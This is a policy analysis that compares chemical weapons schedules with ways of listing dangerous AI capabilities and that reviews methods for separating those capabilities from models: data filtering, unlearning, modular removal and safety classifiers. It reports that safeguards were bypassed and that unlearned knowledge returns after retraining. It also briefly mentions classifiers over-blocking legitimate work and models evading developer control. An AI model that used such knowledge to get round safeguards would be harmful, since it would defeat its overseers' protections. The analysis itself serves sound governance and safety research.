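Many chemists would reply that making and using a poison has always been harder than designing one. A weapons maker has to obtain the ingredients and equipment, produce the chemical safely, make enough of it, keep it stable and deliver it to the victims. The working group accepts much of this and says that weapons makers have historically needed practical knowledge that comes only from experience, such as how to fix a failed reaction or scale one up.

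Predictions can also be wrong. Costanzi and Koblentz report that computer studies of Novichoks did not match the very high toxicity that the former Soviet chemist had described. If calculations and reports can differ for chemicals that a weapons programme studied for years, a model's ranking of molecules that nobody has made deserves considerable caution. A list of 40,000 candidates may contain very few that would work as weapons, and identifying them would require dangerous experiments.

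This is a strong argument against treating the 2022 experiment as proof that AI can produce chemical weapons, but a weaker reason to ignore the trend, because AI is starting to help with the later stages too. Planning tools can suggest reactions and conditions, and automated laboratories can do some of the work that used to require a trained chemist. The group judges that these tools lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis, but does not claim that they remove the need for materials and equipment.

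The difficulty also depends on how much poison someone wants. Making and spreading enough nerve agent for a battlefield is an industrial project that others have many chances to notice. The Salisbury attackers needed only a small bottle. AI probably makes more difference to a small group that has some training and equipment but lacks experience than to a government whose own weapons chemists could already do this.

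Even molecules that nobody has made cause a problem for the schedules. Governments can wait until someone uses a new poison, as they did with the Novichoks, and then spend a year or two listing it. Or they can act on predictions and decide which of thousands of untested chemicals deserve controls. The Schedule 1 criterion on structure would cover close relatives of listed agents. Less familiar chemicals could be hard to list because they would have no history as weapons and no measured toxicity. Russia's fifth proposed addition failed in 2019 because the OPCW's staff doubted that its chemicals met the criteria, even though those chemicals were real and had been described in publications.

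## Choosing what an AI schedule would list

Each entry on the chemical schedules is a molecule or a family of molecules. A government drafting an AI schedule would first have to decide what kind of thing to list. It would have several options, but none is as easy to recognise as a molecule.

### What others have taken from the Convention

Writers who compare chemical and AI controls draw on different parts of the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines the OPCW and four other security arrangements, focusing mainly on institutions. It concludes that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification powers, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, and enough technical expertise to keep up with the field.

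*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows the Convention's control of precursors and treats computing power as the ingredient to restrict. It proposes a register of chipmaking equipment in three tiers: the main machines and design software, then critical components and materials, then the equipment for packaging finished chips. This comes close to an actual schedule, and most of its entries are physical goods that customs officers can count. But the tiers follow the stages of manufacturing, whereas the Convention sorts chemicals by weighing their danger against their lawful uses. The paper's claim that the OPCW's system makes covert weapons programmes difficult to maintain is also too generous, because Syria hid part of its arsenal for more than a decade.

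*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which an international body would classify restricted AI research as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which they must prevent. Restricted research includes finding ways to train powerful models with far less computing power. The body could move the boundary between the two classes as conditions change. That would be much quicker than amending the chemical schedules, but it would give one body a great deal of power over what scientists may study.

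Other proposals start from the OPCW's expertise. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) points out that AI companies are hiring their own chemical weapons specialists, who don't have to report to any international body. He wants companies to submit their weapons-related test results to outside experts. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* goes further, arguing that the Convention should govern AI tools for designing and making chemicals.

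The comparison is also open to doubt because AI models, unlike chemicals, are not physical. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governments have much more trouble controlling things that are not physical. He did not study chemical weapons, but his finding helps explain why so many proposals list chips, which inspectors can check much as they check chemicals. Writing a list for the models themselves is harder.

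### Listing uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already contains two lists of uses. Its prohibited practices include social scoring, exploiting people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, and most attempts to read emotions at work or in school. Its high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, are legal but subject to requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

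An amendment that took effect in July 2026 added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

Regulators can identify a use from what a system is for and what someone did with it, without measuring the model's abilities. A list of uses also goes out of date slowly, because a use such as fraud stays the same when the software improves, although the EU needed to add a use to its list within two years. Many other countries have chosen the same approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions with any prohibitions mostly prohibit ways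 of using general-purpose models.

A prohibited use often becomes visible only after the harm. None of the EU's prohibited practices concerns mass-casualty weapons or hacking, which criminal law already covers, and a person planning either will not declare it. A list of uses therefore works like the Convention's general purpose criterion in defining what is illegal, but inspectors would still need an equivalent of the chemical schedules to identify which models to examine.

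### Listing models by the computing power used to train them

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training will take. This total, called training compute, is therefore AI's closest equivalent to a chemical's tonnage. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training.

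Neither number measures danger. A small model trained on carefully chosen biological data could be more useful to a poisoner than a much larger one trained mainly on novels and web pages. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) therefore recommends that regulators test for dangerous capabilities whatever a model's size, including on ordinary computers. A training threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, although using more of it can often let the model solve harder problems.

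Compute thresholds go out of date quickly too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, well below California's threshold, and about 4.4 × 10^24 after three years, also below the EU's. The pace may have changed since 2023, but a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as long as training keeps getting more efficient.

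A rule tied to one technical feature stops working when someone gets the same result another way. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when a projectile released it. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany's first large chlorine attack was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters.

The EU has partly allowed for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold, designate a dangerous model that falls below it, and accept a developer's argument that a model above it is harmless. California requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. With such corrections, compute can be a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, much as the Convention uses tonnage to choose among plants that make unlisted chemicals.

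### Listing data and specialised tools

Of the things an AI schedule could list, hazardous training data is the most like a chemical. An expert can read a file of measurements showing which mutations help a virus spread, and a government can name that file in a schedule. The entry would go out of date slowly, because the measurements stay dangerous for as long as the virus does. Evo 2's developers applied the idea themselves when they left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the DNA their model was trained on.

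A data list would miss documents that a model looks up online after training, and knowledge that it works out from harmless sources. It would also come too late for anything already published. It may be most useful for new laboratory results that only a few institutions hold, since those institutions could still restrict access.

Specialised tools, such as programs that plan chemical syntheses or design proteins, are also fairly easy to name, because a regulator can distinguish them by their function and training data. A 2025 paper by Pannu and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, proposes a narrower approach that draws on existing rules for risky biological research. Evaluators would test models trained on biological data before release, concentrating on capabilities that could help start a large outbreak.

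Listing AI tools by function is difficult because the same function can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Drug designers use toxicity predictions to discard poisonous molecules. In their 2022 experiment, Urbina and colleagues essentially reversed that preference to favor toxic molecules. A list that named toxicity predictors would cover much of the drug industry.

The category's boundaries are also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), a safety document for a life sciences model, has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as biology. Meanwhile, general-purpose models can increasingly do the work of separate scientific programs or operate those programs for the user. A list of tools may work for a few years and then miss the products that most people use.

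### Listing tested capabilities

Most proposals aimed at catastrophic harm name capabilities, and SB 53 comes about as close to doing so as any law has. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess these risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not ban models that can do the listed things.

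In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or people must never do with it. According to the same survey of twenty jurisdictions, the organisers' workshops have since converged on six areas. The survey also reports that a red line on capabilities would require a developer to show, before selling a model, that the model lacks a specified dangerous ability. That is hard to prove, because a low test score does not rule a capability out.

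The largest AI companies have their own lists in voluntary policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability that call for extra safeguards. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for each category it tracks. The Google DeepMind entry below is based on the September 2025 version of its policy, and the EU entry is based on the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

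| List | Weapons | Hacking | AI research or loss of control | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading the control of the developer or user | Acts such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
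| Red lines workshops | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offensive cyber capabilities | Loss of control | Mass manipulation, children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons |
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons | No threshold | Automated research; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | Others under study, including nuclear and radiological |
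| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Automated AI research; early work on misalignment | Harmful manipulation |

All six lists include mass-casualty weapons and five include hacking, so governments would have a starting point. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists share origins. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

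The lists also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $10 billion of property would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

OpenAI, like the Convention, has criteria for choosing what to track. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* summarises the five: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A capability must meet all of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, whereas governments need only take the Convention's criteria into account. The bigger difference is that none of OpenAI's criteria concerns lawful use, which was important in sorting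 the chemicals. The criteria can therefore help identify a dangerous capability, but not decide how lightly to control one that is also useful.

The main difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Many tests use questions about hazardous subjects, and *The LLM Mirage* points out that a model may answer them well without being able to plan a workable synthesis or a means of delivery. The paper proposes defining each test by its data, scoring, conditions of use and hardware, so that two laboratories could get the same result.

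AI companies do not yet have precise thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use them. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An equivalent chemical rule would require governments to declare "a significant amount" of sarin and let each company decide how to measure it.

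A treaty would also need a fixed baseline for measuring "help." As AI improves, any one model adds less to what people can already get from other models, so a definition that counted only that added help would make the danger seem to disappear. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world in which people had only the best AI of 2023.

Capability lists go out of date quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, while governments have amended the chemical schedules in only one round since 1997. Models also move quickly between levels. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased Astra model. It confirmed the rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. By comparison, the Convention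 gives the OPCW's Director-General 60 days just to evaluate a proposed change.

### An illustrative draft

The draft below applies the Convention's criteria to four capabilities. It is an illustration only, and the placings in the last column are provisional.

| Capability | History of harm | Danger | Role as a precursor | Lawful use | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with mass-casualty weapons | Nobody has publicly tied a mass-casualty attack to it | Very high | Close to the final stage, though the user still needs materials | Small, mainly in defence and public health | Schedule 1 |
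| Finding and exploiting software flaws | AI agents have broken into real systems during tests | High | None needed, since a working exploit is itself the weapon | Large, mainly in defending software | Schedule 3 |
| Automated AI research | None directly | Indirect but possibly very high | Can produce models with the other capabilities | Valuable, with few users at the highest level | Schedule 2 |
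| General reasoning and coding | Part of most misuse | Low by itself | Needed for all the others | Enormous | Unlisted, but watched |

**Help with weapons** fits Schedule 1 best. Like sarin, it has few innocent uses, and governments could allow exceptions for defence laboratories, as the Convention does. An entry might cover the ability to give a person with basic technical training substantially more help in making and using a mass-casualty weapon than the AI of 2023 could.

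This placement depends on how the capability is defined. It has almost no market if it is defined as help with a weapon. But testers usually measure it through tasks such as finding out why a cell culture died or a reaction failed, and drug companies pay for that work. If it is defined by those tasks, it belongs on Schedule 3 or on no list. Chemistry does not have this problem, because thiodiglycol is the same molecule whether its owner is making ink or mustard gas, and the negotiators could look up its market.

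A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for **hacking** if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On danger alone, that capability belongs on Schedule 1. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

Software makers need hacking capabilities to find their own flaws before criminals do, which is why OpenAI wants defenders to have them. The Convention's guidelines put a chemical with a large lawful market on a less restrictive schedule, as they did with phosgene. Hacking would therefore go on Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls, even though OpenAI rates the capability at its highest level.

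Phosgene has to be made and moved by the tonne, so Schedule 3 can set thresholds by quantity. An AI model has no equivalent quantity, since one copy can attack many targets. Placing the ability to exploit software flaws on a stricter schedule than the ability to find them would help only a little, because security researchers often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real.

**Automated AI research** resembles a precursor because it harms nobody directly, but a model that can do it could help build models with the other listed capabilities. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress. Few organisations could use such a model to its full extent, so Schedule 2, which covers dangerous precursors with modest markets, seems the nearest fit.

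The fit is still poor. The commercial criterion for Schedule 2 concerns how much industry produces, and AI research has no comparable measure of quantity. The market would look small if drafters counted users, but it might be among the largest in the world if they counted the money at stake. Automated research could also make every other entry outdated sooner by producing new capabilities faster than governments could list them.

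**General reasoning and coding** contribute to all three of the other capabilities, but they are what most customers pay for. Like chlorine, they are too common to be worth listing. Developers should instead declare the most powerful general-purpose models, as governments declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

The biggest difficulty is that one product can have several of these capabilities. A chemical can be on only one list. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* applies the Schedule 3 criteria only to chemicals "not listed in other Schedules". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated its new GPT-6.2 Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. If High and Critical were the thresholds for listing, Astra could fall under all three schedules at once.

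If a model had capabilities on several schedules, drafters would have to choose whether the strictest schedule governed the whole model or each schedule governed only its own capability. The first option would subject a general product to rules meant for something with almost no lawful use. The second would require developers to restrict one capability and leave the rest alone, which is possible only if that capability can be separated from the others.

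The ratings show that thresholds can separate some models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day as Astra, and Sol fell below the High level for self-improvement. But the two had the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology, so a schedule would have treated them alike on those entries.

### The objection from generality

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, a technology so general that banning it would have been like banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. They were writing about military AI, but the comparison leads to the main objection to any AI schedule, that a list cannot name a capability.

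Whether a substance is sarin has a yes-or-no answer, but AI capabilities vary by degree. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and reported mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). When models improve on one test and do worse on another, any threshold will separate models with nearly the same abilities.

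Dangerous capabilities also come from ordinary skills. A model that gets better at reading papers, planning experiments and correcting its own mistakes will get better at weapons work too, even if its developer never wanted that. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI runs it because open-ended scientific creativity might lead to threats that nobody has foreseen, and a schedule that fully applied this reasoning would have to list creativity itself.

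Finally, a capability has no structure that anyone can write down. A chemist can tell from a drawing whether a new molecule belongs to a scheduled family, but a developer cannot tell from a model's weights what the model can do. The developer has to train the model and then test it, as OpenAI did with Astra, so unlike a company that makes sarin, it may possess a listed item before it knows it. A law against possessing a capability could therefore punish developers for results they did not predict, unless it gave them time to test and respond.

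A list would also have to specify whether it covered the model as sold or the underlying model. SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, all built on the same underlying model but with different safeguards. One version, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. Listing the model as sold would leave out what a thief could do with the weights, while listing the underlying model would give developers no credit for safeguards that work.

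If the objection is right, each entry will be either so narrow that a small change in testing avoids it or so broad that it covers every leading model.

### What the Convention does without a list

The Convention depends less on molecular structure than the objection assumes. Its basic ban applies to toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covered the chlorine used in Syria and the Novichok used in Salisbury even though neither was on a schedule at the time. Inspectors also monitor general production capacity by visiting plants that make no scheduled chemicals.

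Standfield's *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021) makes a similar argument about outer space, where almost any satellite could damage another and critics say nobody can define a space weapon. She suggests defining the offence by effects and intentions. Governments have already done this with lasers. Lamberth and Scharre note that the international ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. They judge the ban successful so far.

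The chemical lists also contain arbitrary lines. Their guidelines distinguish chemicals that would, could or might serve as weapons. Negotiators chose 100 grams as a workable threshold for declaring production of a nerve agent, though no chemical property makes that figure the right one. Companies could plan around it because everyone measured grams in the same way. AI regulators could accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold if they agreed on the test.

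On this view, an AI schedule would be one part of a larger system. Criminal law would ban harmful purposes regardless of which model was involved. The schedule would be a short list of tested capabilities that trigger extra duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to declare and test them even if they had no listed capability, so that regulators could learn of new dangers before the schedule covered them. The EU and California already have parts of this system, since both use compute to decide which developers must look for dangers that compute doesn't measure.

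This answers the claim that governments cannot write a useful list. It is less convincing about general capacity, because a chemical plant is further from being a weapon than a capable model is. To make nerve agent, the plant's owner must get precursors, adapt the equipment and run the process, and each step takes time and leaves traces. A general-purpose model with a listed capability needs no conversion, so the user only has to get past its safeguards. If regulators checked the leading AI models as rarely as inspectors visit plants that make unlisted chemicals, they would miss far more serious problems than those inspectors do.

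A ban based on purpose would also be harder to enforce for AI models than for chemicals. Under the principle of consistency, inspectors can reject a false explanation for a chemical when the quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose. But a vaccine laboratory and a weapons maker could use the same model, and each would need only one copy, so inspectors couldn't tell them apart by quantity.

Regulators could apply the consistency test to access instead. A company that writes advertisements does not need a model without biological safeguards, just as it does not need sarin. A vaccine laboratory might need such a model and could explain why. The test requires someone to control who gets which version, so it could work for models that developers keep on their own computers but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download without giving a reason.

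## Separating a listed capability from a general model

If a schedule listed help with biological weapons but not a model's other capabilities, the developer would need a way to restrict that help without degrading the rest of the model. Researchers can test whether this is possible by comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one, measuring how far the listed capability falls and whether others fall with it. They also check whether further training restores the listed capability, which matters most for open-weight models.

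Developers can separate a listed capability from a general model in four main ways. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data, remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, screen requests and answers, or give the full model only to vetted users. Filtering and removal aim to keep the knowledge out of the weights, while screening and vetting leave it there and restrict its use.

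### Filtering the training data

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. To filter that text, a developer first decides what counts as hazardous. A smaller AI model, called a classifier, then scores every document for how hazardous it looks. The developer discards everything above a chosen score and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower cut-off removes more hazardous documents but also more ordinary science.

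Anthropic tried to do this by filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, filtering the data for only one model in each pair. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed one third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, code, prose and natural science did not fall significantly.

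A loss of one third is modest, and the unfiltered model knew so little about these subjects that it had little to lose. The experiment is better evidence that filtering can spare a model's other abilities than that it can remove much of the targeted knowledge. The researchers gave the model's size only as "medium", and they did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

The researchers also found that hazardous text is hard to define. They compared six kinds of classifier, and a large model working from written instructions was the most accurate on test documents. Running it on all the training data would have taken too much computing power, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filtering. The researchers suspect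 that their test documents, which an AI had written, were too unlike real ones. When they filtered more aggressively, the model mainly got worse at ordinary chemistry and biology.

A stronger result came the same month from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about those threats and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training on the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* notes that safeguards added after pretraining had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

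This is the best evidence so far that a developer could release an open-weight model without one kind of dangerous knowledge. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when given it, for instance through a search tool, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them. The protection will therefore weaken as models do more of their own research online.

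Some companies already filter their training data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had done so for an open-weight model, focusing on hazardous biological knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large companies could easily afford such work but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well filtering works on the largest models, which a schedule would be most likely to cover.

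### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering the training data can't change a model that has already been trained, and retraining a large one is very expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers can reverse ordinary training, so that each adjustment makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text. They can also look for the parts of the model where the knowledge seems to be stored and disrupt them. Either method can damage useful skills, so researchers have to test those as well.

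Unlearning has produced disappointing results. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt on a model with 800 million weights. After further training on the hazardous subjects, the model performed nearly as well on them as one that had never unlearned anything. The researchers concluded that MaxEnt suppresses a capability without removing it. Filtered models of the same size resisted the same training well.

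In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues found a similar weakness in RMU, another common method, using a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. About 50 further training steps restored the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed. With their own technique, which separates the knowledge during pretraining, restoring it took 350 steps.

These models are tiny by commercial standards, and larger ones might behave differently. But the experiments show a problem for any schedule based on tests. A regulator who tested an unlearned model and a filtered one on the day of release could give both the same low score, although the unlearned model would regain the capability after a little training. Tests of open-weight models would therefore have to include an attempt at retraining. Suppression is less of a problem when the developer keeps the weights, because users cannot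 retrain the model without the developer's help.

### Storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering has another drawback, which is that a vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the developer threw away. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would solve this at enormous cost. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the research company AE Studio, developed a cheaper alternative with Anthropic and call it GRAM. It works like this:

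1. Before training begins, the developer adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each hazardous subject.
2. When the training text is about virology, the model uses its general weights and the virology module together to predict the next word. Training then adjusts mainly the module and often leaves the general weights frozen.
3. When the text is about something else, training occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
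4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module from the version that most customers use and keeps it for approved laboratories.

The researchers first tried this on two million simple children's stories. After they deleted the module for a topic such as aliens, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never seen a story about that topic. They then trained the 800-million-weight model on web text, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the text.

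A model's score on a subject is the fraction of training at which an unrestricted model predicted that subject's text equally well, so a score of 0.5 means the model does only as well as the unrestricted one did halfway through. On this measure, deleting a GRAM module removed a subject nearly as well as filtering did, and the removal was about as robust to further training. General performance stayed close to the unrestricted model's. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions, while GRAM needed one run to produce a model whose four modules can be combined in 16 ways.

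GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. This is encouraging, because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. Shilov and colleagues found a related advantage on Wikipedia, where their method removed biology while keeping other knowledge better than either of two filters did. The model still picked up some biology from other articles when they filtered out only those labelled as biology, and it lost a lot of harmless knowledge when they also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Their method used about 5% more computing.

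The largest GRAM model had only 5 billion weights, and nobody had yet trained one to follow instructions as a chatbot does. The tests measured how well the models predicted text about a subject, not what they could help a person do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any product and is not sure it ever will.

The larger restricted models were better at the removed subjects than the smaller restricted ones. Removal still seemed to work better as the models grew, because the gap between a restricted model and an unrestricted one of the same size widened. But if a schedule set a fixed threshold, such as substantially more help than the AI of 2023 could give, a large enough model might cross it even without the relevant module.

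### Screening requests and answers

Most commercial safeguards check how people use the model and leave its knowledge intact. The developer writes down which content is allowed, uses an AI to produce many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trains classifiers on them. These classifiers run alongside the main model. If one flags a request or an answer, the system can stop the reply or pass the request to a weaker model.

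Anthropic published the first detailed results for this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the model produced it. In automated tests, the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

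Running a full classifier on every exchange is a significant expense for a company with millions of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage alternative. A simple probe of the main model's internal activity screens every exchange, using very little computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which adds a separate classifier model. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed roughly a fortieth of the computing used by an earlier version that ran a full classifier on everything.

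These figures suggest that screening has almost no drawbacks when classifiers look for a narrow range of material on weapons of mass destruction, which few customers ask about. A classifier that has to cover most of cybersecurity or biology will block far more legitimate work, as Anthropic found when it released Fable.

Classifiers also need someone to run them, and a person who has downloaded the model's weights can leave the classifier out. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about its filtering research, argues that suppressing knowledge this way can only plausibly work when people reach the model through systems the developer monitors.

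### Fable and Mythos, one model sold in two forms

Anthropic's two most powerful products are the fullest commercial test of separability so far. In April 2026 the company gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect important software, and considered it too dangerous for anyone else. Less than three months later it released a public version of a Mythos-class model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public model still had the dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic had built classifiers to keep the public from using them.

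The current versions date from 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Customers can reach it in three ways:

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted organisations in cybersecurity or life sciences | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan |
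| Cybersecurity | An older model, Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, such as those to write attacks | Looser safeguards for approved security teams | Mythos scans the customer's own code for flaws |
| Biology | Another older model, Opus 5, answers most research requests | Looser safeguards for approved researchers | Not offered |

Claude Security divides access more finely than the other two. Its customers receive a list of flaws that Mythos found in their software, but they cannot give Mythos instructions. Similarly, a cancer patient can be treated with a Schedule 1 mustard agent without having permission to make it.

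The safeguards make a large difference to what the public can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports a test in which models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Fable's classifiers fired so consistently on security tests that Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5, performed most of the work in them. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 gave the public no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did.

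This is strong evidence that a company can divide access, but it is weaker evidence about requests whose purpose is unclear, because the tests consist of plainly security-related tasks. The restriction is also relative, since a blocked user still gets an answer from a model that was one of the best available a few months earlier. Each time Anthropic replaces the fallback with a newer model, the public will get more of the restricted capability.

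Cybersecurity safeguards at first somewhat reduced performance on other tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), highlights results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test with 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards, even though none of those fields is cybersecurity.

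The side effects seem to have shrunk since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a different test of scientific work. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while keeping virology and toxicology off limits, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says the latest safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks added no protection.

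Fable still contains the dangerous capability. It has the same weights as Mythos, so a thief who stole them would get the unrestricted model. The public version's safety depends on its classifiers, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult to defeat, "though not impossible".

The US government has already dealt with such a failure. Soon after Fable 5 came out in June, someone found a technique that got past its safeguards. The government responded with export controls, and both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable. They returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Although Fable was supposed to be the safe version, the failure of one safeguard led the government to restrict the whole product. It could not have restricted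 the hacking ability alone, because that ability was not stored separately from the rest of the model.

Governments approve the makers of Schedule 1 chemicals, whereas Anthropic mostly decides for itself which organisations may use Mythos, though it started its life sciences programme in partnership with the US government. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. These precautions are sensible, but they are company policy, and another company with a similar model could choose weaker ones.

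### Biology, hacking and autonomy compared

The four methods work much better for some capabilities than for others. The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence in this section.

| Capability | What it mostly depends on | Can developers remove it from the weights? | Can they restrict access to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Specific facts and procedures | Partly, with little harm to other skills in small models | Yes, though much ordinary biology looks similar |
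| Offensive hacking | Ordinary coding skill | Probably not without making the model worse at programming | Yes, for tasks that are clearly offensive |
| Autonomous AI research | Planning, judgement and most other skills | No obvious way | Only for particular topics |

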